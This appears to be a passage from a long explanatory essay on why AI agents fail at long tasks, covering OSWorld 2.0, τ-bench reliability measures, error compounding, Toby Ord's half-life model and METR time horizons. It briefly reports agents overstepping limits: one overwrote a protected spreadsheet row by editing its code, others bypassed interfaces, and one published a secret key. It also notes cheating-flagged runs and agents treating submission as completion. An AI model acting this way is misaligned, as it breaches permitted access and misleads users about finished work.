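The newest agents are also faster. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes for an OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median task takes a person about 96 minutes. In 2025, agents were usually much slower than people, even on tasks lasting a few minutes.

Cost depends heavily on the agent. In XLANG Lab's tests, Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task. It completed only about one in five, so each completed task cost around $350, more than many people would charge for 1.6 hours of office work. Sai cost $15.70 per task, or about $56 per completed task. These figures don't include the time someone would need to check which tasks the agent had completed.

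### Why did the same model score 83% and 21%?

Claude Opus 4.8 completed about 83% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Its scores imply that it earned only about 43% of the available credit on the OSWorld 2.0 tasks it failed, so it was usually far from finishing them. Strict marking, under which a single wrong field in an expenses form fails the whole task, may explain some of the failures but is not the main reason for the lower score.

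Task length is another part of the explanation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. Every model XLANG Lab compared scored zero on tasks longer than 163 minutes.

Yet even the score on the shorter tasks is far below the roughly 80% that such models achieve on OSWorld-Verified, so the two benchmarks must differ in more than task length. XLANG Lab also found that, of the tasks a person could do in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard.

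The first OSWorld mostly tests whether an agent can carry out a clear instruction in one program. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 often leave out something the agent needs, or change it halfway through. In a task about purchase orders, new messages in a team chat replace an earlier rule and later change the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could both operate a spreadsheet, but they failed to keep track of what they were supposed to put in it. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one colleague's approval.

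Agents also had trouble recognising when to ask for help. In one task, the agent applies for a form that a student needs for a US visa, but some of the financial evidence is missing. In the weaker attempts, the agent submitted the application without that evidence, although it could have asked a simulated user.

The models also made little effort to correct mistakes. XLANG Lab sorted the steps of each attempt by purpose and found that recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of steps for every model. In the expenses task, an agent checked the bank charges and submitted the claim, but the final form could still have wrong fields or missing documents. The agent treated submitting the claim as completing it, much as Devin had returned a colour theme that did nothing.

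Giving the agents more time did not solve this. GPT-5.5's full-completion score was almost the same with a limit of 150 steps as with 500. Opus 4.8 scored fewer than eight points higher than GPT-5.5 but used about six times as much text. XLANG Lab concluded that agents need better ways to remember the state of a task and catch their own errors, and that larger models or budgets would matter less. The second part of that conclusion looked doubtful by November because newer models had raised the scores considerably, although their developers may also have improved how the models handle memory.

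### Which failures came from the websites?

Almost none of the failures in these benchmarks came from websites that blocked agents. Xue and colleagues removed tasks on websites with CAPTCHAs or other strong protection against automated visitors. XLANG Lab avoided the problem by building its own copies of 31 web services, including an email provider and a bank.

This makes the benchmarks better at measuring the models, but it also makes the scores too optimistic for the open web. Operator relied on the user to solve CAPTCHAs. A shop can also block an agent altogether, as Amazon did to Meta's Muse, and even a model that completed every task on OSWorld 2.0 could not place an order at a shop that blocked it.

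OpenAI deliberately limited some of what Operator would do, blocking it from gambling websites and training it to decline banking transactions. These limits would have frustrated a customer who expected an agent for any website, but they reflect OpenAI's caution rather than the model's ability.

Some of the remaining failures also come at least partly from the product rather than the model. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an advertisement drifts across a hotel booking page. The model correctly locates the button that closes it, but the button has moved by the time the scaffold clicks. A person would close the advertisement without thinking. A faster loop might fix the problem even with the same model.

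The choice of scaffold matters on live websites too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 56.3% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks with Anthropic's own computer-use tool. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports at most 39.3% for the same model in Browser Use. The two evaluations may have graded differently, and the websites had changed in the meantime, but those differences probably don't explain the whole 17-point gap. Cost varied even more. GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold scored 42.3% for $171 in total, while Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use scored 40.0% for $1,577.

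Better agents could give websites more reason to block them. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of 216 attempts, for example by reading a web application's internal data through the browser. One agent published a project's code along with a secret access key that it should have removed. Such behaviour gives some support to Amazon's stated worries about security, though those worries may also be convenient for a company that wants to protect its advertising income.

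## Why does a working demonstration say so little about long jobs?

Watching Claude Opus 4.8 finish a few of OSWorld-Verified's short tasks would not have warned a buyer how badly it did on the long ones in OSWorld 2.0. Much of the reason is that a customer needs the agent to work every time, not just once as in a demonstration, and a long job gives it more chances to fail.

### One success in ten tries, or three in a row

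In OpenAI's tests, Operator found a suitable Seattle townhouse in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate for that request was 30% and the attempts were independent, someone who recorded ten attempts would have about a 97% chance of getting at least one successful video (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A customer who needed the same search to work three times in a row would have a 2.7% chance (0.3³).

A viewer can't tell how many failed attempts came before the one in a demonstration video. This is a problem even when the demonstration is honest and unedited, unlike Cognition's disputed Upwork video.

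Researchers use two measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@k ("pass at k") is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* succeed. For a single task with success rate *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. The two are equal for one attempt, and the gap between them widens as *k* grows.

Pass@k suits work that is easy to check. A programmer can have an agent write ten versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that passes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where an agent usually gets only one chance with each customer.

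To estimate both measures, a tester runs each task *n* times, counts the successes and looks at every group of *k* runs. For example, eight runs contain 28 different pairs. If four of the eight runs succeeded, six pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 6/28, or 21%. Another six pairs consist of two failures. The remaining 22 contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 22/28, or 79%. The tester then averages each measure over all tasks.

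In τ-bench, the agent works for a simulated shop or airline. It has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and a second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more money. The agent succeeds only if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the information she asked for.

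GPT-4o, the best model Yao and colleagues tested, completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. In one failure, the policy allowed only one exchange request per order and told the agent to collect all the items first. GPT-4o exchanged one item immediately, so the customer could not exchange the second.

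Those results are from 2024, but newer models show the same kind of gap. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks.

| Model | At least one success in 20 (pass@20) | Success in all 20 (pass^20) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

Kimi-K3 could do almost every task at least once, but a business could have relied on it for fewer than one in five. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came second with 46.9%, although it ranked fifth by single-attempt success rate.

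Even these figures may be slightly too high. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 attempts on 44 tasks, which is 8.7% of the total rather than 11.8%. The higher figure probably comes from raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which gives a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts a value of 36% instead of zero.

The best agent can depend on whether the buyer can check its work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once in five attempts on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra earned full credit on all five attempts at 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 is therefore the better choice for a buyer who can test several versions, while Astra suits one who needs the first version to be right.

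A stable benchmark score also doesn't show that an agent will be reliable on any particular task. Claude Fable 5.1's overall score on the same benchmark barely changed from one round of attempts to the next, yet its results on individual tasks varied more than any other model's. Good and bad luck on different tasks cancelled out in the average, which doesn't help a customer who has only one task.

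### How small error rates add up

Suppose a job has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the job. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is *p*^*n*. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of finishing a 20-step job.

The agent completes jobs of length *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p* half the time, which follows from setting *p*^*n* equal to one half. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for any success rate *s*, *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

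| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it removes nine mistakes in ten and lets the agent do jobs ten times as long. A benchmark of single steps would show hardly any improvement. Sinha and colleagues named their paper after this illusion, in which progress can seem to be running out on short tests while the length of job a model can finish is still growing fast.

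By the same arithmetic, one successful short demonstration is nearly useless for comparing agents. An agent with 99% accuracy per step would complete a ten-step demonstration 90% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy would complete it 99% of the time. But on a job of 500 steps, the first agent would succeed less than 1% of the time and the second about 61%.

The formula is compatible with both explanations of the early products' failures. Those who expect a lasting weakness are right that small error rates ruin long jobs. But the formula also implies that modest improvements could turn an agent that fails at nearly every long job into one that finishes most of them.

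The formula *p*^*n* also does not account for the fact that real agents sometimes correct a mistake, or that one mistake can make the next more likely. The real success rate can therefore be well above or below *p*^*n*, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it only as a baseline.

### Toby Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord applied a similar idea to METR's data on time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human expert would need. Ord calls an agent's 50% time horizon its half-life because radioactive atoms also have a constant chance of decaying.

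If *h* is the half-life, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*h*), so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Under the model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of it. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

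Ord thought the model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which needs an extra parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are made of many smaller ones that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

GPT-5 is a useful check because METR published its results after Ord wrote. Its 50% horizon was 137 minutes, so by Ord's reasoning its 80% horizon should have been 44 minutes, but METR measured 26. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, had a 50% horizon of about 162 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 52 minutes, but METR measured 30.

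These measurements are rough. METR's 95% confidence interval for Codex-Max's 80% horizon runs from 9 to 80 minutes, and Ord's prediction is well within it. But Ord's model tends to err in the same direction for other models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts a ratio of about three. All of these figures come from METR's first set of tasks, and METR (2026) has since re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set.

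### Some tasks always work and others never do

METR's repeated runs suggest why the prediction for GPT-5 was too high. METR reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-5 usually got the same result each time it attempted a task. METR plans six runs of each task, and GPT-5's runs either all succeeded or all failed on about two-thirds of tasks. If every task had a 50% success rate, six runs would all match on only about 3% of tasks.

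*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern in METR's data on 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed. The expected figure would have been about 60% if success had depended only on the model and the length of the task, with each run independent.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks shortens the 80% horizon, even if the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. On 97-minute tasks, the agent completes about 11% of the hard ones and 89% of the easy ones, so its overall success rate is 50%. Its success rate is 80% on tasks of about 20 minutes, compared with about 31 minutes if every task had a half-life of 97 minutes.

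Hard tasks lower the average success rate even when they are short, and easy tasks raise it even when they are long. Ord had already warned in a footnote that averaging over tasks with different failure rates could hide a constant rate within each task.

The mixture also explains why GPT-4o did not do worse on τ-bench. With a 61% chance on every shop task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 2% of them. The actual figure was close to 25%, so GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and much weaker on others.

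Demonstrations can also mislead because a company can choose a task from the third that always works, perform it live ten times without a failure and still give buyers no information about the other two-thirds. Repeating the demonstration doesn't help, because its success comes from the choice of task rather than luck. Buyers would learn more from ten different tasks tried once each, especially if they chose the tasks themselves.

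Knowing in advance which tasks belong to which group would help even more, but Answer.AI's testers could not work that out in a month with Devin.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation of METR's curves, one that doesn't treat a long task as a chain of steps. It suggests that a task's length works like a chess player's rating. A stronger opponent is harder to beat throughout the game, and a longer task may likewise be inherently harder, rather than just having more places to fail. In the simplest version, an agent's odds of success are its 50% horizon divided by the task's length. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 34 minutes, which is somewhat closer to METR's 26 than Ord's 44 is.

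### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

An agent's failure rate could also change during a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ). Here λ sets how long the agent typically lasts, and κ sets how its failure rate changes. The rate is constant if κ is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1.

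Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. It was about 0.37 for METR's human testers. Hamilton suggested that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI models make random errors throughout.

This convinced Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. The new curve also fits GPT-5 better, since with a κ of 0.7 it predicts an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

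But the new curve adds uncertainty about highly reliable work. It fits the data about as well as METR's curve, yet according to Ord, the 99% horizon it implies is only a twentieth as long as the one METR's curve implies. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. So nobody knows how short a job has to be for a given agent to almost never fail at it.

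Ord may also have given up the constant rate too soon. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like Hamilton's can't show whether the failure rate falls during a task. The mixture of easy and hard tasks above would make the rate appear to fall even though it stays constant within each task, because nearly all the successes at longer lengths come from easy tasks.

Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If an agent's failure rate is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a similar two-hour task once, because both require two hours without a failure. If the agent completes both one-hour runs more often than it completes the two-hour task, the second hour of the longer task must be riskier than the first.

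Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In METR's older data, the results for the five strongest models suggested a rising rate. The results from the newer data were less consistent, and the effect disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

Even a clear result could mean either that agents fail more as they go along or that long tasks are harder for them than one would expect from the time humans take. The size of the mismatch also depends partly on how one fits the curve. Zhao's curve for GPT-5 is steeper than METR's and implies an 80% horizon about 29% as long as its 50% horizon, close to Ord's original 32%.

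A better test would vary task length while keeping everything else the same. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with computer-generated tasks and 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task type, success declined roughly as *p*^*n* predicts. The other eight showed a threshold or cliff pattern, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length and then failing. A short demonstration of such a model would be especially misleading, because the model would succeed almost every time.

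### When an agent follows its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know why models fail at long tasks when each step is easy. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" was 45 and "chair" was −12, the correct totals would be 45 and then 33. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

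Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of the smaller models tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99%, its chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69, so its accuracy must have fallen as it went along.

One possible cause was the growing length of the prompt, and another was the model's own earlier mistakes in it. To separate their effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

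The largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so length alone did not explain their errors. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that this happens because language models learn to predict likely text, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes may be another mistake.

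Self-conditioning means that errors are not independent, because one error raises the chance of the next. This may help explain why bad results in Auto-GPT's prompt spoiled later steps in 2023. Sinha and colleagues found the same effect in ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop, three benchmarks on which researchers had tested Auto-GPT.

Asking models to check their own answers only partly solved the problem, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

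Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3, a model with 670 billion parameters, couldn't reliably add even four numbers from the list. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers correctly at least 80% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. By the formula above, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

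That is strong evidence against a permanent limit on how long a model can follow simple instructions. It is weaker evidence about real jobs, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. An agent filling in an expenses claim has to choose among many possible actions, often without being given a plan. Numbers can also be added in any order, while many real jobs require one step to be finished before the next can start.

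#### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Later experiments suggest that self-conditioning has not gone away completely. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong answers earlier in a conversation reduced models' performance by 10% to 62%. When seven open models got a hard multiple-choice question wrong, they often repeated a wrong answer already in the prompt, even though the experimenters had picked it at random. Seeing answers in the prompt also made models more confident, whether or not the answers were right.

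*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested small models on programming problems. Showing a model its own failed program lowered its success rate by 6.1 percentage points compared with starting afresh. Adding correct solutions to other problems, which lengthened the prompt by a similar amount, did no harm, so the damage came from the failed attempt and not the extra length. The effect appeared in models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters but faded in one with 7 billion, so this form of the weakness may not matter much for the far larger models in commercial agents.

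Deleting mistakes from the prompt can help when they exist only in the text, as removing earlier turns did with the running totals in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. But agents also change things outside the prompt, and *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) found that deleting the record can then make matters worse. If an agent has saved the wrong flight to a file, deleting that step from its prompt leaves the wrong file in place and removes the best clue that it needs correcting.

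Adding text meant to help a model is risky too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a running count without errors, but the count went wrong in every trial when the experimenter put a block of irrelevant text before each step. When the rules were repeated before each step, the model began within 25 steps to make mistakes in recognising items it had already seen, again in every trial. Developers can't assume that a scaffold that works for ten steps will still help after a hundred.

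### When an agent repairs its mistakes

An agent that can repair its errors can finish a long job without a perfect run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates this with a simple model. At each step, an agent that is on track has a 3% chance of making an error. After an error, each step has a 5% chance that the error ruins the job and some chance that the agent repairs it.

With no repairs, the agent has about an 11% chance of getting through 100 steps without ruining the job. Its chance of success rises to about 44% if it has a 10% chance of repairing an error at each step, and to about 77% if it has a 50% chance. The agent makes new errors at the same rate in all three cases. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why an agent's ability to find and fix errors can matter more than how often it makes them.

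Newer models seem to be better than the original GPT-4 at recovering from mistakes. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a newer model. The newer model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while GPT-4 often repeated an action that had already failed. Both still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for information.

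*ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated survival world, found that most agents eventually recovered when the program returned an explicit error, though often after many attempts. They did much worse when they got no signal that something was missing. For example, an agent could follow a counter through a long repetitive job and then forget the small final steps that had no counter.

That difference helps explain why agents have done better at programming, where a failed test reveals a mistake, than at office work, where an expenses form with the wrong date usually goes through with no warning.

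*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents fail at long tasks because they seldom notice or reverse a single early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often than on short tasks. This conflicts with Sinha and colleagues' finding that accuracy can fall from step to step, though perhaps only to a limited extent, since the reasoning models they tested did not show self-conditioning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a study of 2,518 agent runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors.

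If hidden errors are the main problem, outside checks could make agents more reliable even before the models improve. For example, a scaffold could compare an expenses form with the receipts before submitting it. But somebody has to build a separate check for each kind of work, which is hard for a product marketed as able to do any job.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that the independence of errors is a useful starting assumption, not an established law. It finds that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. A short demonstration is a particularly poor guide to that risk because it usually ends before an unnoticed mistake can affect anything else.

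## How long after the launches did the promised abilities arrive?

If the products of 2023 to 2025 fell short only because they launched too early, the abilities their makers promised should have arrived within a few years. In programming, much of what Cognition promised did arrive. By February 2026, less than two years after it announced Devin, the best agents could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person a full working day.

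That comparison relies on METR's time horizons, the most widely used record of how agents have improved. The record is much more reliable for 2023 to 2025 than for the newest models.

### How METR turns test results into a time horizon

In January 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a set of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The longest take a person about 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and software that marks the result as a success or a failure.

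METR measures a task's length by paying professionals to complete it as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and about four typically attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. For example, if two people finish in 30 minutes and two hours, the task counts as one hour long, while an ordinary average would be 75 minutes.

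METR then runs the agent six times on every task. Software flags runs that look like cheating, and human reviewers decide how to score them.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. If *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the task's length in minutes, the curve is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*. A more capable agent has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes.

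Suppose an agent's results give an *α* of 6 and a *β* of 0.75. Its 50% horizon is 2⁸, or 256 minutes. The same curve predicts that the agent will complete 83% of one-hour tasks and 19% of 16-hour tasks.

Because one curve covers tasks of every length, an agent's results on short tasks affect its estimated ability on long ones. This helps when there are few long tasks, but it means the horizon is accurate only if METR chose the right shape of curve. The same two numbers also determine the 80% horizon, so METR (2026) cautions that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate.

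### From under four minutes to a working week

The first six rows of the table below come from METR's January 2026 update. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by the technology news site The Information.

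| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
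| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | Not stated |

The horizon grew roughly 200-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The growth would still be about 46-fold if the true figure were at the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 and at the top of the interval for GPT-4.

METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time has fallen. In March 2025, it calculated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In its January 2026 update, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

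Some of that acceleration came from changes to the test tasks rather than from better models. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new set has a slightly different mix of difficulty but is better overall.

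On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal gives the new doubling time as about 3.6 months.

### How early was Devin?

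Completing an eight-hour task is a modest test for an "AI software engineer", since human engineers do a day's work every day. When Cognition announced Devin in March 2024, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 was among the strongest models available, with a horizon of 3.6 minutes. Reaching eight hours, or 480 minutes, would take log₂(480/3.6), or about 7.1, doublings of that horizon.

The expected delay is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. The table shows the result for each of METR's estimates.

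| Doubling time | Delay from March 2024 | Eight-hour horizon expected |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (March 2025 estimate) | 49 months | April 2028 |
| 4.3 months (January 2026, models since 2023) | 30 months | September 2026 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 25 months | April 2026 |
| 2.9 months (January 2026, models since 2024) | 21 months | December 2025 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The best models therefore passed eight hours between those releases, 20 to 23 months after Cognition's announcement.

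The last row fits well partly because METR calculated that rate from some of the same models. A forecast made in advance is a fairer test. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes on the original task set. An eight-hour horizon was 3.1 doublings away, so at seven months per doubling it should have arrived around December 2026, but it arrived almost a year earlier.

Cotra's first forecast was also too low. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours, which so far looks too high. The November figure is about a working week, or 40 hours, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

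The smaller abilities promised for Devin arrived sooner. One feature took Answer.AI's tester 90 minutes by hand. That was longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon in February 2025, but o3's horizon reached two hours that April, three months after Answer.AI published its trial. On short desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 beat the human score on OSWorld 14 months after OpenAI launched Operator.

The eight-hour date is too favorable to Devin because it assumes a 50% success rate, and few companies would keep an engineer who failed at half of their days' work. The tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time are much shorter.

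METR's human testers were also new to each project. If a regular employee needs only a third of the time they do, a day's work for that employee is a 24-hour task by METR's measure. Reaching that length takes another 1.6 doublings, or about half a year. The horizon of roughly a week that METR reported in November also covers that. By this estimate, Devin was two to three years early for tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check.

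### How early was Auto-GPT?

The same calculation is much less reliable for Auto-GPT. Suppose that building up a business, as Richards's agent was meant to do, takes one person a year, or 2,000 hours. That is 15 doublings from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes. At 4.3 months per doubling, an agent would reach it in August 2028, more than five years after Auto-GPT's release.

Starting instead from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and doubling it every 3.6 months gives July 2028. The two dates agree because they extend the same trend, so their agreement isn't evidence that either is right.

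No task in Time Horizon 1.1 is close to 2,000 hours long, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set. Such a task would also be hard to write. METR times only the people who succeed, but many people who try to start a business fail, and some who succeed are lucky. An agent could make good decisions for a year and still lose money because a competitor cut its prices.

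Cotra's more basic objection to horizons of this length is that a project that long may really be many shorter tasks, like METR's thousand one-hour mathematics problems. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide among several people, and one that takes years of work nearly always has to be divided.

If all very long projects could be divided into shorter tasks, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some agents would manage the project and divide up the work, while others did the tasks and kept written records. Once agents could do tasks lasting a few weeks, further doublings in task length would matter very little, and agents might be able to run a year-long project well before 2028.

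Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on a large project benefit from an understanding of the whole that never gets written down. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months of skilled work. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring a long task by the days a large team would need instead of the hours one person would need.

Cotra mentions several very large programming jobs that agents have already done, including a web browser, a C compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run) and the conversion of a large game. Each would take a person weeks or months, and the agents did them imperfectly but better than their measured horizons suggested. However, these jobs have unusually precise specifications. A compiler can be checked by running test programs through it, while an agent running a shop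 could spend months on the wrong product before the mistake showed up in the sales figures.

### Training on tasks with checkable results

OpenAI trained GPT-4 mainly to predict text and then to write replies that people rated highly. Neither kind of training required the model to finish a job with dozens of steps. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

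For example, a developer might give a model a faulty program and a command line, and ask it to fix the bug. The model makes 16 attempts, each with many steps, and four pass a set of automated tests. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices in those four attempts and less likely to repeat the choices in the other 12. The developer repeats this with thousands of other tasks.

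If the model passes more often when it rereads the error message than when it repeats the same command, training makes it more likely to reread error messages, without anyone having to write out how to find a fault. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of the early agents, which was that GPT-4 often repeated an action that had already failed.

MIT Technology Review credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America. The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained this way to reason at length, in September 2024, and METR's doubling time is shortest for models released since 2024. Developers also used more computing power over the same period, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

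Better scaffolds probably contributed less, at least to METR's results. In late 2025, METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a system developed by the UK's AI Security Institute. On the new tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes with one system and 57 with the other, and o3's was 116 and 119. These differences are too small to explain a 200-fold rise, but both set-ups were fairly simple, so the comparison doesn't rule out larger gains from a more elaborate scaffold.

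Reinforcement learning needs results that can be checked, preferably within minutes and without a person, as programming tests allow. It is much harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction or running a business. Reinforcement learning has therefore brought Devin's promise closer, but it is least suited to fulfilling Auto-GPT's.

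Software can also check the results of METR's older tasks, so these tasks measure agents on the kind of work that suits this training best. According to MIT Technology Review, the central question is how far the gains carry over to other work. The November update found that models still fell short of people on tasks that require judgement.

The recent pace may also be temporary. Developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their training budgets, but once it is a large part, they can increase it only as fast as the whole budget grows.

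### When the agent cheats

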